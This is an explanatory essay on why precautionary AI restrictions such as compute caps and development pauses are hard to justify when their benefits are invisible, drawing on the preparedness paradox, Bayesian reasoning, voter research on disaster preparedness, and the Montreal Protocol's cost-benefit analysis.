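# Justifying precautionary AI restrictions whose benefits are delayed and cannot be seen

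## Why successful precaution is hard to defend

A precautionary restriction is a limit that a government imposes before a harm has occurred, because it believes that waiting for proof would do too much damage or leave it too late to act. Quarantine at the first sign of an epidemic is an old example. Proposals for AI take three main forms. A compute cap is a legal limit on the computing power a developer may use to train or run an AI system. A pause stops the development of AI systems above a stated level, either for a fixed time or until developers meet a condition. A deployment limit sets who may use a finished AI system, what they may use it for, or which tests must come first.

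Precautionary AI restrictions have drawbacks that people notice straight away, such as a product that does not launch or a research programme that stops. When they work, the benefit is a disaster that does not happen. This makes them hard to defend, because people would also see no disaster if there had never been any danger. Steven Novella (2024), in *How To Prove Prevention Works*, whose main example is the Y2K computer bug, points out that the absence of disaster fits both accounts, so anyone can use the history to support the view they already held.

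The counterfactual benefit of a restriction is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe this difference, but people can estimate it, and some harms make this much easier than others. Recurring harms leave a record. *The paradox of prevention* (Chapman 2001) reports that road deaths in Australia fell from 3,321 in 1981 to 1,759 eighteen years later, although the population grew. Drivers cannot identify the crashes they were spared, but the fall is visible in the statistics. A harm that would strike only once, or has never yet struck, leaves no such record, so the estimate has to come from a model or from a place that went without the precaution. Such a place can change minds quickly. In early 2020 Italy was about ten days ahead of other European countries in the coronavirus epidemic, and *Successful containment of coronavirus means we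 will learn less about it* (Boudry 2020) credits the shift in European opinion largely to what people saw there. If every leading country adopted an AI restriction, that kind of comparison would not be available.

Epidemics show why it can be a mistake for a government to wait until a danger is plain, even though waiting would avoid the difficulty of defending precaution. *Mechanics of pandemics* (Contreras, Dönges and colleagues, 2026) explains that when each infected person infects R others, and R is above one, a measure that comes k generations of infection late has to control an outbreak roughly R^k times larger. With R at 2, five missed generations mean an outbreak 32 times the size. But the paper also notes that most transfers of a pathogen from animals to humans spread no further, and that the earliest warning signals are indirect and probabilistic. A government that acts early enough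 to matter will therefore often act against outbreaks that would have died out anyway. The warnings in those cases are false alarms, because they lead to burdensome action against a danger that would not have materialised. A policy of early action can be right on the whole and still produce more false alarms than prevented epidemics.

### The preparedness, prophet's and prevention paradoxes

The preparedness paradox is that a successful precaution makes the danger look to the public, in hindsight, as if it had never been serious. General Omar Bradley used the phrase before a US congressional committee in 1949 for a different problem, the dilemma between an army too weak to fight and one too expensive to keep. The present sense spread with COVID-19, though the idea was familiar in public health long before. Chapman wrote of prevention in 2001 that "it succeeds when nothing happens", and imagined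 a television series about it to show how badly it would do against a hospital drama. Patients usually know their surgeon's name, but hardly anyone could name a member of a road safety committee. *Paradox of success and public perspective* (Messinger Cayetano and Crandall, 2020) compared the pressure to lift social distancing to a patient stopping antibiotics after two days because the drugs are working.

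As that comparison shows, the paradox is dangerous in practice because people can form the mistaken belief while the precaution is still preventing the harm, which can lead them to remove it.

In *The Prophet's Paradox*, a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Alex Tabarrok writes that "the more the prophet is believed beforehand, the less they are credited afterward." He asks how much credit the captain of the Titanic would have received for avoiding the iceberg, and mentions a critic who cited the ozone warnings of the 1980s as a predicted disaster that never came. Drawing on voting research, he argues that if voters don't give credit for disasters that did not happen, politicians do better by managing emergencies than by avoiding them. He finds the same attitude in British pandemic planning. The UK COVID Inquiry concluded that planners had concentrated on the effects of a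 disease and neglected preventing its spread, and Matt Hancock, the health secretary at the time, told the inquiry much the same. The post comes from Tabarrok's paper *Pandemic Preparation Without Romance* (2025), and in the paper's abstract he attributes the failures of 2020 to "myopic voters, bureaucratic gridlock, and fear of blame". He expects that better leaders would have run into the same obstacles.

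A good warning also changes the outcome it predicts, which Boudry calls a self-defeating prophecy. On 16 March 2020, a team at Imperial College London published a model of the British epidemic. It projected about half a million deaths with no measures and about 250,000 with the best combination of milder measures. Within days, the government moved to much stricter ones. When Neil Ferguson, the report's lead author, then lowered his forecast, sceptics said he had admitted to being wrong. Ferguson replied that his estimate for an uncontrolled epidemic had not changed, and that the lower figure reflected the new measures. Boudry argues that critics should compare a restriction with the deaths expected without it, rather than with the actual toll. The rule is sound, but it gives a good deal of power to whoever produces the expected figure, and Boudry himself grants that the Imperial numbers could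 have rested on a faulty assumption.

The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose introduced the term "prevention paradox" in 1981 for measures that bring a large benefit to a population but very little to each person who takes part. Writers often use it for the difficulty of defending successful precaution, which is a different idea. Rose reasoned that a large group at small risk can produce more cases than a small group at high risk. In his figures for Down's syndrome, mothers under 30 had a risk of only 0.7 per 1,000 births, but they had 78% of all births and therefore about half of the cases. Mothers aged 40 and over, whose individual risk was many times higher, had 13% of the cases. A programme to reduce the total must therefore reach the low-risk majority, most of whom would have been fine without it. According to *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability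 in substance use prevention*, public support may be weak as a result, because many people have to change their behaviour to prevent comparatively few cases.

Rose's paradox concerns how a benefit spreads across people, while the preparedness paradox concerns whether anyone can see that there was a benefit. Seat belts show the difference: each driver gains little from wearing one on a given day, but a country can count the lives saved. The confusion between the two paradoxes seems to have come from Germany, where the virologist Christian Drosten, the government's leading adviser on the coronavirus, told an interviewer that the "prevention paradox" kept him awake at night, as Deutscher Präventionstag reported in *Germany’s leading coronavirus expert Christian Drosten on the ‘prevention paradox’* (2020). Drosten was worried about people who doubt a danger because the measures against it worked.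 Someone defending an AI restriction may well face both problems, and would then need to explain why individuals should accept a burden for a collective gain, as in Rose's paradox, and provide evidence that the gain exists, as in the preparedness paradox.

### How two people read the same quiet outcome

Even careful people who use Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, can reach very different conclusions, so ignorance alone does not explain the preparedness paradox.

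Suppose Ruth and Martin both think there is a 50% chance that a danger is real. The government imposes a restriction, and nothing happens. They differ on one point. Ruth thinks the restriction would block the harm nine times in ten if the danger were real, and Martin thinks it would do so one time in ten. Let p be the starting probability that the danger is real, and q the chance that the precaution blocks it. If there is no danger, a quiet outcome is certain. If there is a danger, a quiet outcome has probability q. Bayes' rule then gives:

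belief after a quiet outcome = (p × q) / (p × q + 1 − p)

For Ruth this is 0.45 / 0.95, or about 47%. For Martin it is 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9%. They started with the same estimate of the danger, saw the same event and reasoned correctly, but Ruth still thinks the danger was about as likely as not to have been real, while Martin thinks it probably wasn't.

In this example, a real danger would have caused a disaster unless the restriction blocked it, so Ruth's 47% and Martin's 9% are also their estimates of the chance that the restriction prevented one. If the disaster would have cost $100 billion, Ruth credits the government's restriction with an expected saving of $47 billion, and Martin credits it with $9 billion. If the restriction had cost $20 billion, Ruth would think it was well worth the money and Martin would think the money was wasted.

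Other starting points give the following beliefs after one quiet outcome.

| Starting belief that the danger is real | Precaution blocks 10% | Precaution blocks 50% | Precaution blocks 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 5% | 9% |
| 50% | 9% | 33% | 47% |
| 90% | 47% | 82% | 89% |

Since q cannot exceed 1, a quiet outcome can never raise anyone's belief that the danger was real. At best, belief falls only a little, and only among people who already think the precaution works. The dispute between Ruth and Martin is therefore about the mechanism, meaning the steps by which the restriction is supposed to stop the harm. More evidence of calm will not persuade Martin, but evidence about the mechanism might, such as tests in which the safeguard stopped a simulated failure, or a place that lacked the safeguard and suffered. In the bottom row of the table, a person who began at 90% but shares Martin's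 low opinion of the precaution ends at 47%, the same as Ruth, so a justification also needs evidence of the danger that does not depend on how things turned out.

The example assumes that a real and unblocked danger would certainly have struck by now. Many dangers would not, and some are better modeled as an accident with a 10% chance of happening in any given year. A quiet year is then likely in any case, so even with his low opinion of the precaution, Martin should lower his belief in the danger only from 50% to about 48% after one. People who declare a warning refuted after a few months are usually assuming, without saying so, that the harm was due at once. Longer quiet periods are stronger evidence against the danger, however. If it would strike every year unless blocked, even Ruth's belief drops to 37% after five quiet years and 26% after ten.

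### The tiger repellent

A quiet outcome can also lead people to credit a precaution that did nothing. The standard illustration is a joke about tiger repellent sold in New York City, where the absence of tigers is taken as proof that it works. Quiet Babylon's *Averting Disaster* compares the joke to vaccination programmes, whose defenders could make the same argument, to show that an overblown response and a successful one look almost identical afterwards. Novella uses the version from *The Simpsons*, in which Lisa tells her father that a rock keeps tigers away and he offers to buy it. Novella also cites doomsday cults, whose members can claim, when the world doesn't end as predicted, that their faith prevented it.

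In the formula, the buyer of the repellent has set p to 1. Someone certain of the danger will keep believing in it however many quiet days pass, and will see each one as another success. A person caught in the preparedness paradox makes the opposite mistake. They forget the precaution, which amounts to setting q to 0, so the formula gives 0 and they conclude that there was never any danger.

A quiet outcome is some evidence that a precaution works, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the danger was. Suppose someone thinks a precaution is equally likely to be good, with a 90% chance of blocking the danger, or nearly useless, with a 10% chance. If the danger had a 50% chance of arising, a quiet outcome raises this person's confidence that the precaution is good from 50% to 63%. If the danger was very unlikely, like tigers in New York, and had one chance in a thousand of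 arising, confidence rises only from 50% to 50.02%.

In *Das Präventionsparadox-Paradox* (2021), an opinion piece for the German newspaper *Die Welt*, the University of Bonn philosopher Markus Gabriel wrote that officials had used alarming forecasts to defend the gravest limits on basic rights since the founding of the Federal Republic. When the forecasts failed, he wrote, officials appealed to the prevention paradox, claiming that the forecasts had failed because people heeded them. Gabriel called this a bogus argument. He has a point about the logic, because the claim adds no evidence for the forecast, and a forecaster who was simply wrong could make it too. This doesn't show that the German forecasts were wrong. To decide that, one has to look at the evidence that originally supported them.

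Novella suggests several ways to check whether a precaution worked. One is to compare places or periods with and without the measure. Measles, for example, drops sharply in each country that introduces the vaccine and rises again when vaccination falls. Another is to check whether the effect grows with the dose, as lung cancer does with the length and intensity of smoking. Simulations help if the models behind them have predicted other things correctly. Above all, Novella asks whether there is a clear mechanism and whether the danger was plausible to begin with, and demands more data the less plausible the claim is. Lisa's rock fails on both counts, because a rock has no clear way to repel tigers and there were none nearby. The Imperial College episode suggests one more test, which is whether forecasts with and without the measure were published before anyone knew the result. The Imperial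 team had done this, so critics could check Ferguson's later explanation against a written record, which they could not do if a forecaster decided only afterwards that the precaution must have worked.

### Legitimacy when nobody can see the result

A restriction needs public acceptance as well as a good argument. Legitimacy is public acceptance that a decision was rightfully made, and political scientists distinguish several grounds for it. Fritz Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, took two of them from Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people (input legitimacy) and for the people (output legitimacy). Input legitimacy makes a decision binding because it expresses the preferences of those who must obey it, for instance through elections, while output legitimacy makes it binding because it solves problems that people cannot solve on their own or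 through the market. Vivien Schmidt (2013), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added "throughput" legitimacy, which concerns the process between input and output and depends on whether officials work competently, explain themselves, publish their reasons and listen to the groups affected. Schmidt (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, also calls this procedural legitimacy.

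Scharpf and Schmidt were writing about the European Union, not precaution, but their categories explain well why successful precaution is hard to defend. A government that prevents a disaster has no visible result to show, as it would after building a bridge. It has only an estimate of the harm avoided, and Martin does not believe the estimate. Output legitimacy is therefore weak exactly when the policy has worked. Scharpf's account adds another difficulty, because he also counts as output what governments refrain from doing, such as abusing majority power against individuals or minorities, and breaches of these limits are easy to see. So a restriction may get all the blame for the rights it limits and almost no credit for the harm it prevents, which is roughly the position Gabriel describes.

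One response is to ask people to judge the decision by what the government knew when it decided. The essay on Quiet Babylon argues for this with an example from American football. In the 2010 Super Bowl, the New Orleans Saints opened the second half with a surprise onside kick, a short kick-off that the kicking team tries to recover. Such kicks work about 60% of the time when the other side does not expect them, so it was a good bet. It worked, and commentators called the coach gutsy. Had it failed, they would probably have called him reckless for the same decision. The principle is hard to fault, but voters would have to set aside the outcome, which is the basis of output legitimacy.

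That leaves the other two grounds, consent and procedure, which Schmidt finds work differently. Input and output can partly make up for each other, so wide participation may excuse a mediocre result. Good procedure cannot make up for either, because the public is unlikely to forgive a bad policy or a lack of consent just because officials followed the rules well. But oppressive, incompetent, corrupt or biased conduct casts doubt on both the result and the consent. The case for a compute cap or a pause therefore rests mostly on consent, which a government has to win while the danger is still uncertain, from people who know what they will have to give up. A scandal could destroy that consent. If it emerged that one AI company had quietly drafted the cap to hold back its rivals, the government would have no visible success to point to in its defence.

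## Find out what voters reward

A government that needs consent for a restriction has to know whether voters will reward prevention, punish it or ignore it. Elections also test output legitimacy directly, because voters can only reward results they notice. Natural disasters provide evidence, since researchers can compare how spending before a flood and spending after it affect a government's vote.

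### Relief wins votes and preparedness does not

The political scientists Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared how voters responded to federal spending on disaster relief and on preparedness. Relief meant spending after a disaster, such as payments to farmers who had lost their crops. Preparedness meant spending beforehand, on flood control, firefighter training or hurricane planning. Across the 3,141 counties of the United States, they totaled each kind of spending over the three years before each presidential election from 1988 to 2004, then looked at how well the president's party did in each county. They left out Alaska, which does not report its results by county.

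Counties differ in ways that affect both spending and voting. A farming county may receive a lot of crop relief and also vote Republican every time. Healy and Malhotra therefore gave each county its own baseline (a county fixed effect) and each election its own baseline (a year fixed effect). This compares a county with itself at other elections, after removing whatever moved the whole country that year. They also accounted for disaster damage and the party's previous result in the county.

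Voters rewarded spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative and too small to distinguish from zero. The estimate was precise enough that a reward even a sixth as large as the one for relief is unlikely.

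Preparedness was still a very good investment. When a county's preparedness spending over two election cycles was 1% higher, its disaster damage in the next cycle was about 0.105% lower. National damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so an extra 1% of preparedness spending, or $6.7 million, would save about $49 million. That is $7.37 saved per dollar within a single cycle. Flood defences keep working after that, so Healy and Malhotra added the later savings, using a 4% interest rate and assuming that the protection wears out by 6% a year, which raised the total to about $15 per dollar. This is an average over projects that the government chose to fund, and the next project in line would probably return less. Even so, from 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent about $16 on relief for every dollar on preparedness.

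This result may not carry over to AI restrictions. A year fixed effect removes anything that affected every county alike, so this method cannot detect credit a president earned nationwide, and a compute cap or a pause would be a national policy. The government also spent only $1.59 per person on preparedness over three years in the 2000 election cycle, too little for anyone to resent much. Healy and Malhotra showed that voters did not reward cheap, local prevention, but they did not test how voters would treat an expensive national restriction.

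### Five explanations, and whether they fit AI

Healy and Malhotra suggested five reasons for the missing reward and tested most of them indirectly. Malhotra later acknowledged in an article on the political science site Good Authority that they had no direct evidence of why voters behave this way.

One possible reason voters reward relief but not preparedness is that people care more about what they receive themselves. Most relief is paid to particular people, whereas a levee protects everyone behind it. The data partly support this explanation. Relief paid to individuals won votes, and relief for shared purposes, such as clearing debris, won none. Healy and Malhotra could not properly run the same test on preparedness spending, because only 0.4% of it went to individuals. The explanation fits AI restrictions well, because nobody would receive a payment for a catastrophe that a pause had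 averted, while every company that had to stop work would know what it had lost.

Observability is a weaker fit. Voters may never hear about preparedness, since journalists cover rescues more than drainage works. Healy and Malhotra checked whether large projects won votes where small ones did not and found no sign of this, but they had no data on news coverage. A pause in AI development would certainly make the news, though people would mostly know about the inconvenience. Airport security after the attacks of September 2001 is an encouraging comparison, because passengers can see the precaution whenever they fly. Healy and Malhotra suggest that governments spend readily, perhaps too readily, on airport security for this reason.

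Voters may also fail to reward preparedness because they can't tell which president to credit. A levee may hold back its first serious flood years after the president who paid for it has left office. To test this, Healy and Malhotra looked separately at projects that began and ended within one presidential term, about 45% of preparedness spending, and found that these won no votes either. Voters were therefore probably not just confused about who had paid, though the flood could still have come after the term ended. Voters would know which government imposed an AI restriction, but its burdens would begin before the next election, and the harm it was meant to prevent might not be expected until long after.

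The preparedness paradox arises because people cannot see what would have happened without a precaution. Someone who receives a relief payment can tell how much it helped, but nobody sees the damage that a levee prevented. Healy and Malhotra did not test this explanation. The explanation applies even more strongly to AI than to floods, because floods recur often enough for them to have calculated the $7.37.

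Finally, voters may be short-sighted. Healy and Malhotra found that spending in the year before an election had much the same effect as spending over three years, so voters were not simply responding to the most recent spending. But the test does not rule out short-sightedness about the future, since a voter could remember three years of spending and still care little about a flood ten years away. For AI, short-sightedness matters less if people expect the harm soon.

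A disaster elsewhere can raise voters' support for prevention for a while. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, Californians approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control with 64% of the vote. In Los Angeles County, which stood to gain little directly from most of the spending, 67% voted in favour. This support can fade quickly, even among a disaster's victims. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named hurricane protection as their top concern. The questions differed a little, but hardly enough to explain so large a drop.

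Governments may also be able to make prevention visible without a disaster. In the late 1990s, a federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters with local businesses and community leaders. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in vote share for the Democrats, who then held the presidency, was 1.9 points more favourable in participating counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, because the counties may have differed in other ways.

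### What people choose when someone asks them

Election results show how people voted, but researchers have to ask people to learn why. For *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) surveyed 2,618 Americans online and asked each to divide $100 million between preparing for disasters and providing relief afterwards. The median respondent gave 48% to preparedness. Respondents also read about a river that floods once every ten years and a dam that would reduce the damage by about $20 million. Each saw one of three prices for the dam, chosen at random, and said how likely they were to vote for it.

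The dam was a bargain at all three prices. It would save about $2 million in an average year, so even at $14 million it would pay for itself in about seven years. Average support, on a scale from 10 to 100, was 63 at $14 million, 65 at $8 million and 68 at $2 million. The difference in support between the two higher prices could be chance. Cutting the price from $14 million to $2 million raised support by only about five points.

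People who had lived through a disaster did not consistently support preparedness more than people who had not, whether Bechtel and Mannino measured experience by respondents' own reports or by records of injuries and damage in their area. An AI accident, likewise, may not make the people it affects more supportive of precaution. Patient respondents were more supportive. The most patient gave preparedness about two percentage points more of the budget than the least patient, and their support for the dam was six to seven points higher.

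Information also changed people's choices. One randomly chosen group read that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. On average, this group gave preparedness $5.25 million more than the control group's $44.4 million, an increase of about 12%. Republicans and Democrats responded to a similar degree. Reading about the kinds of relief the government can provide hardly changed another group's answers, perhaps because people already had relief in mind.

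A government restricting AI would struggle to write an equivalent of the Katrina sentence, which cites a real disaster with a known cost. The government could help its case by publishing what the restriction will cost. *Preferences for Prevention* (2023) describes an experiment by Talbot Andrews and John Barry Ryan, who found that people assume expensive problems have expensive solutions. If that holds for AI, a minister who describes the danger in the gravest terms may lead the public to overestimate the cost of the restriction.

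### Doubt that the benefit will arrive

A voter can care a great deal about the future and still reject a long-term policy, because the promised benefit may never come. Bechtel and Mannino draw on the political scientists Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews, who argue that a policy's consequences become more uncertain the further away they are. Jacobs and Matthews also show that support for long-term reforms depends on whether people trust the officials who would carry them out.

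Suppose a restriction promises a benefit worth $100 in ten years. An impatient voter who fully trusts the promise but discounts the future at 7% a year would value it at about $51 today. A patient voter who does not discount the future but sees an even chance that a later government will drop the restriction would value it at $50. The two would probably give the same answer in a survey, but only the patient voter would value the restriction more if the promise became more credible, for instance because the law was hard to repeal or a body with a good reputation enforced it. People have several reasons to doubt that an AI restriction will deliver its benefits. A later government might lift it, companies might evade it, and developers abroad might carry on regardless.

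Bechtel and Mannino found no link between general political trust and support for preparedness. This is only weak evidence against Jacobs and Matthews, who focused on trust in the particular officials responsible. Trust could also either raise or lower support. Bechtel and Mannino had expected trusting voters to want less preparedness because they could count on the government for relief.

### Why surveys and elections disagree

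Other researchers deny that the public is reluctant at all. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In 2021, 69% wanted the government to put prevention before relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also chose prevention. Respondents do not seem to have chosen it out of politeness to the interviewer, since 30% brought up prevention in their own words before the survey had mentioned either idea, and 33% brought up relief. Support also stayed high after counterarguments, scoring 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1 among people who had read only the case for prioritising prevention and 0.72 among those who had also read the case for relief.

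Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, likewise found the public equally interested in preparedness and relief. According to Gilens and colleagues, respondents in that study wanted their states to spend about six times as much on both, while state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief. Gilens and colleagues also interpret Bechtel and Mannino's results differently, noting that respondents would give preparedness 48% of the budget, a far larger share than the United States currently spends on it, and that more than 60% supported the dam.

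A voting experiment by Gilens and colleagues conflicts most sharply with Healy and Malhotra. They asked respondents to imagine a governor running for re-election who had either increased spending on prevention or declined to, and asked the same about relief. They told respondents that the governor had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for any increase. Spending more on prevention helped the governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. The share who would definitely vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and by 1.5 for relief.

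Stated support and votes measure different things, however. Survey respondents have had the choice described to them, while voters act on whatever information has reached them and also weigh the economy and party loyalty. Everyone in the governor experiment knew exactly what the governor had done, but few real voters know as much about flood grants in their county. Gilens and colleagues make this point, and suggest that voters would reward prevention if the news covered it. That could be right, but it would mean that even large projects, for which Healy and Malhotra also found no reward, went largely unnoticed.

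Referendums fall between the two, because voters can see on the ballot paper what the money is for and don't have to choose a politician. Gilens and colleagues found 11 general-election referendums on disaster preparedness that state legislatures put on the ballot between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved nine of them (82%), compared with 75% of such referendums on all subjects over a similar period, but one more defeat would have brought the 82% down to 73%. Some of the votes also followed a disaster, as California's did. In the last poll before that vote, 60% of those with an opinion were in favour, close to the final 64%.

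People who say they want prevention therefore seem willing to vote for it when it appears on the ballot by itself. There is much less evidence that they will vote for a politician because of it. A large majority for AI restrictions in a survey would be a better guide to a referendum on those restrictions than to how the party that enacted them would do in the next election. The referendums were about public spending, though, and people may feel differently about a rule that takes a product away from them.

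Support can also weaken when a danger recedes. Between 2021 and 2023, as COVID-19 became less prominent, support for spending more on prevention fell by 6.6 points, about twice the fall for relief. Most people still put prevention first. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short says voters are unlikely to punish prevention spending if it is not wasteful, has support from both parties and is explained by officials. If no disaster followed an AI restriction, its critics would say it had been wasteful.

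### Why officials may hold back anyway

*Hoping for the best, unprepared for the worst* (Fox and Van Weelden, 2015) models a policymaker who wants to stay in office. The public cannot see the policymaker's ability or actions, so it decides whether to keep the policymaker based only on how things turn out. Suppose a crisis has a 1% chance of arising in any term. In 99 terms out of 100, the public judges the policymaker on ordinary matters such as schools and roads, so the policymaker puts effort into those. In the remaining term, the policymaker can lose no more than the job, however many people die. The policymaker therefore puts too little effort into prevention, even when a crisis would be so terrible that the public would want the effort spent on prevention.

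This applies more to less visible AI policies, such as hiring staff who can test new systems, than to a pause. Voters would know that a government had halted AI development without having to infer it from the outcome.

A long period without accidents can also make people less careful, even if everyone reasons well. Benoît and Dubra (2007) point out in *The Problem of Prevention* that Challenger exploded after 24 successful space shuttle launches, each of which had made the next risk seem more acceptable. They show that people who are less sure of their estimates revise them more after each success than experts do. Suppose an expert and a member of the public both put the yearly chance of an accident at 10%, but the expert's estimate has the weight of 100 years of observation and the other person's has the weight of ten. After ten years without an accident, the expert's estimate falls to about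 9% and the other person's to 5%. An AI regulator could therefore lose public support while its own view of the danger had barely changed.

*Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) models voters who do not know what motivates their politicians. These voters are fully rational and know that incumbents spend too little on preventing disasters, yet they re-elect them at very high rates and would punish anyone who spent more. This makes sense if voters fear corruption, since politicians can use a benefit that nobody can check as an excuse to give money to their friends. A compute cap could raise the same suspicion if it suited the largest developers. Gilens and colleagues found little sign of such fears about disaster spending, where respondents rated the risk of misused funds as a fairly weak reason to prefer relief to prevention.

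Fishman and Klunover (2020), in *To Act or not to Act?*, reach a more surprising conclusion, which is that invisible success can protect a politician. Their incumbent can pay to prevent a disaster that will otherwise strike with probability p. If she does nothing, she loses the election when the disaster strikes. If she acts, she loses only when voters discover that there was no danger. They may never find out. A floodgate that lets a little water through proves that there was a flood, but a gate that holds completely leaves everyone guessing. Let y be the chance that voters never learn the truth after she acts. Then:

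chance of losing if she does nothing = p

chance of losing if she acts = (1 − p) × (1 − y)

She does better by acting whenever p is greater than (1 − y) / (2 − y). If voters always learn the truth, she acts only against dangers more likely than not. If they learn it one time in ten, she acts against any danger with a probability above about 9%. When voters can't tell whether a danger was real, the government gets no credit for preventing it, but critics can't prove that it wasted money either. On this reasoning, politicians who restrict AI are safer if other countries join in, because if neighbours carried on without harm, voters would see that the danger had been small, or at least not immediate.

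The protection depends on how voters think. In the model, some incumbents know the true risk and others know only the average. If voters also care about competence, acting can count against an incumbent. Uninformed incumbents who always act will act more often than informed ones, so voters start to treat action as a sign of ignorance. The only stable outcomes are that every incumbent acts or that none does, so the informed ones make no use of what they know. If the truth never emerges, voters who opposed action from the start may also decide that the danger was too small to justify the cost and vote the incumbent out.

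## Estimate the harm avoided: the ozone treaty

If voters cannot see what a restriction prevented, the government has to estimate it, and the estimate has to persuade people both before and after the restriction takes effect. The United States made such an estimate in the 1980s for the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and halons, two families of chemicals that destroy ozone. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, spray cans, foams and solvents, and halons in fire extinguishers. Signatories agreed to freeze CFC use in 1989, cut it by 20% in 1993 and by half in 1998, and freeze halon use in about 1992.

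### Acting on a theory

In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina proposed that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere, release chlorine and destroy ozone. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) describes the response. An executive of DuPont, the largest CFC producer, told a Senate panel that the idea was "purely speculative", but American consumers still cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. In 1977 Congress authorized the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate any substance it could reasonably expect to damage the ozone layer and so endanger health. The next year the EPA banned CFCs as propellants in nonessential spray cans. European governments did very little because they thought the science was too weak.

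The spray-can ban was a precautionary restriction that for a while looked like a false alarm. In 1982, members of the US delegation to international talks indicated that they would not have banned aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they had since learned. Three years later, a paper reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40% between 1957 and 1984, and the ban looked wise again. Officials had changed their minds about the ban twice in under ten years, but no one had learned what would have happened without it.

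### What EPA counted

The Reagan administration remained divided after the discovery of the ozone hole. EPA wanted deep cuts, and the White House budget office doubted that they were worth the money. The Domestic Policy Council's *Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), notes for a meeting on 20 May, describes the goal as an environmental policy "in which the benefits outweigh the costs" and calls the potential costs of inaction enormous. Officials had estimates that month that a freeze and a 20% cut would avoid about 993,000 skin cancer deaths among Americans then alive or born by 2075, and that a further cut of 30% would avoid another 78,700. According to Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, whom Sunstein quotes, the breakthrough came when the president's Council of Economic Advisers found that the value of the lives saved far exceeded both industry's and EPA's estimates of the cost.

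EPA published its full estimate after the treaty was signed, in the *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) for the rule that put the treaty into American law. Its staff first projected what would happen with no controls anywhere. They expected CFC use to grow until 2050 and then level off, and ozone to fall by half or more by the end of the twenty-first century. Among Americans born before 2075, they projected about 178 million extra cases of nonmelanoma skin cancer (the common and rarely fatal kind), 890,000 extra cases of melanoma, and about 3.7 million resulting deaths. That is more than three times the number of deaths that the controls were expected to prevent in the May 1987 figures, so the estimate was far from settled.

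EPA valued each death avoided at $3 million and each nonfatal skin cancer avoided at the cost of treating it, with nothing added for pain. It discounted future amounts at 2% a year, so later benefits counted for less. Engineers estimated the costs by pricing the alternatives to each use of CFCs, such as a different chemical, recycling, or doing without the product. The results for four of the options are below, in billions of 1985 dollars. The last column divides cost by benefit.

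| Option | Benefits | Costs | Costs as a share of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide freeze on CFCs | 3,314 | 7 | 0.2% |
| Montreal Protocol | 3,575 | 21 | 0.6% |
| Montreal Protocol, with an 80% CFC cut in the US | 3,589 | 24 | 0.7% |
| Same controls as the Protocol, in the US alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1.5% |

These costs assume that industry would adopt the alternatives quickly. If it were slow, the third option would cost $65 billion instead of $24 billion, still less than 2% of the benefits. Almost all of the benefits came from preventing skin cancer deaths, so the case depended on those deaths and on the dollar value EPA assigned to them. Even at the top of EPA's ranges, the gains to crops, fisheries, plastics and ports add up to about $59 billion, under 2% of the total.

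Sunstein argues that these figures explain why the United States pushed so hard for the treaty. On EPA's numbers, controls were worth about 65 times their cost to Americans even if no other country joined. That is different from a prisoner's dilemma, the situation in which each country does better by leaving the sacrifice to others. But acting alone would mostly have bought time. EPA expected ozone loss in 2050 to be 15.7% without controls, 10.4% if only the United States acted and 1.9% under the treaty. By 2100 the figures were 50%, 49% and 1.2%. Cooperation was therefore worth about $2.2 trillion more to Americans than acting alone. (Sunstein's own totals, such as more than five million deaths, are higher than EPA's 3.7 million because he counts up to 2165.)

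It is harder to tell how much difference the calculation itself made. Sunstein grants that the EPA may have had an interest in favourable numbers, and he cites the policy analyst James Hammitt, who thought a rough comparison without figures would have justified the controls. In a response published with a 2008 version of Sunstein's article, Daniel Magraw criticised cost-benefit analysis as unreliable. The Senate had voted 80 to 2 in 1987 to ask for aggressive action. The numbers seem to have mattered most inside the administration, where they gave officials who distrusted regulation a reason to accept it.

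### The break-even probability

A sceptic can doubt EPA's science and still support the treaty. The reason is that a restriction can be worthwhile even if the danger is unlikely, provided that the harm would be large compared with the cost. Let C be the cost of the restriction, H the harm if the danger is real, and e the share of that harm that the restriction would prevent. If p is the probability that the danger is real, the expected benefit is p × e × H. The break-even probability, p*, is the value of p at which this benefit just covers the cost:

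p* = C / (e × H)

Suppose a restriction costs 100 and would prevent 80% of a harm of 1,000. Then p* is 100 / (0.8 × 1,000), or 12.5%. Someone who puts the probability of the harm at 20% and someone who puts it at 60% can both support the restriction without settling their disagreement, but someone who puts it at 5% should oppose it.

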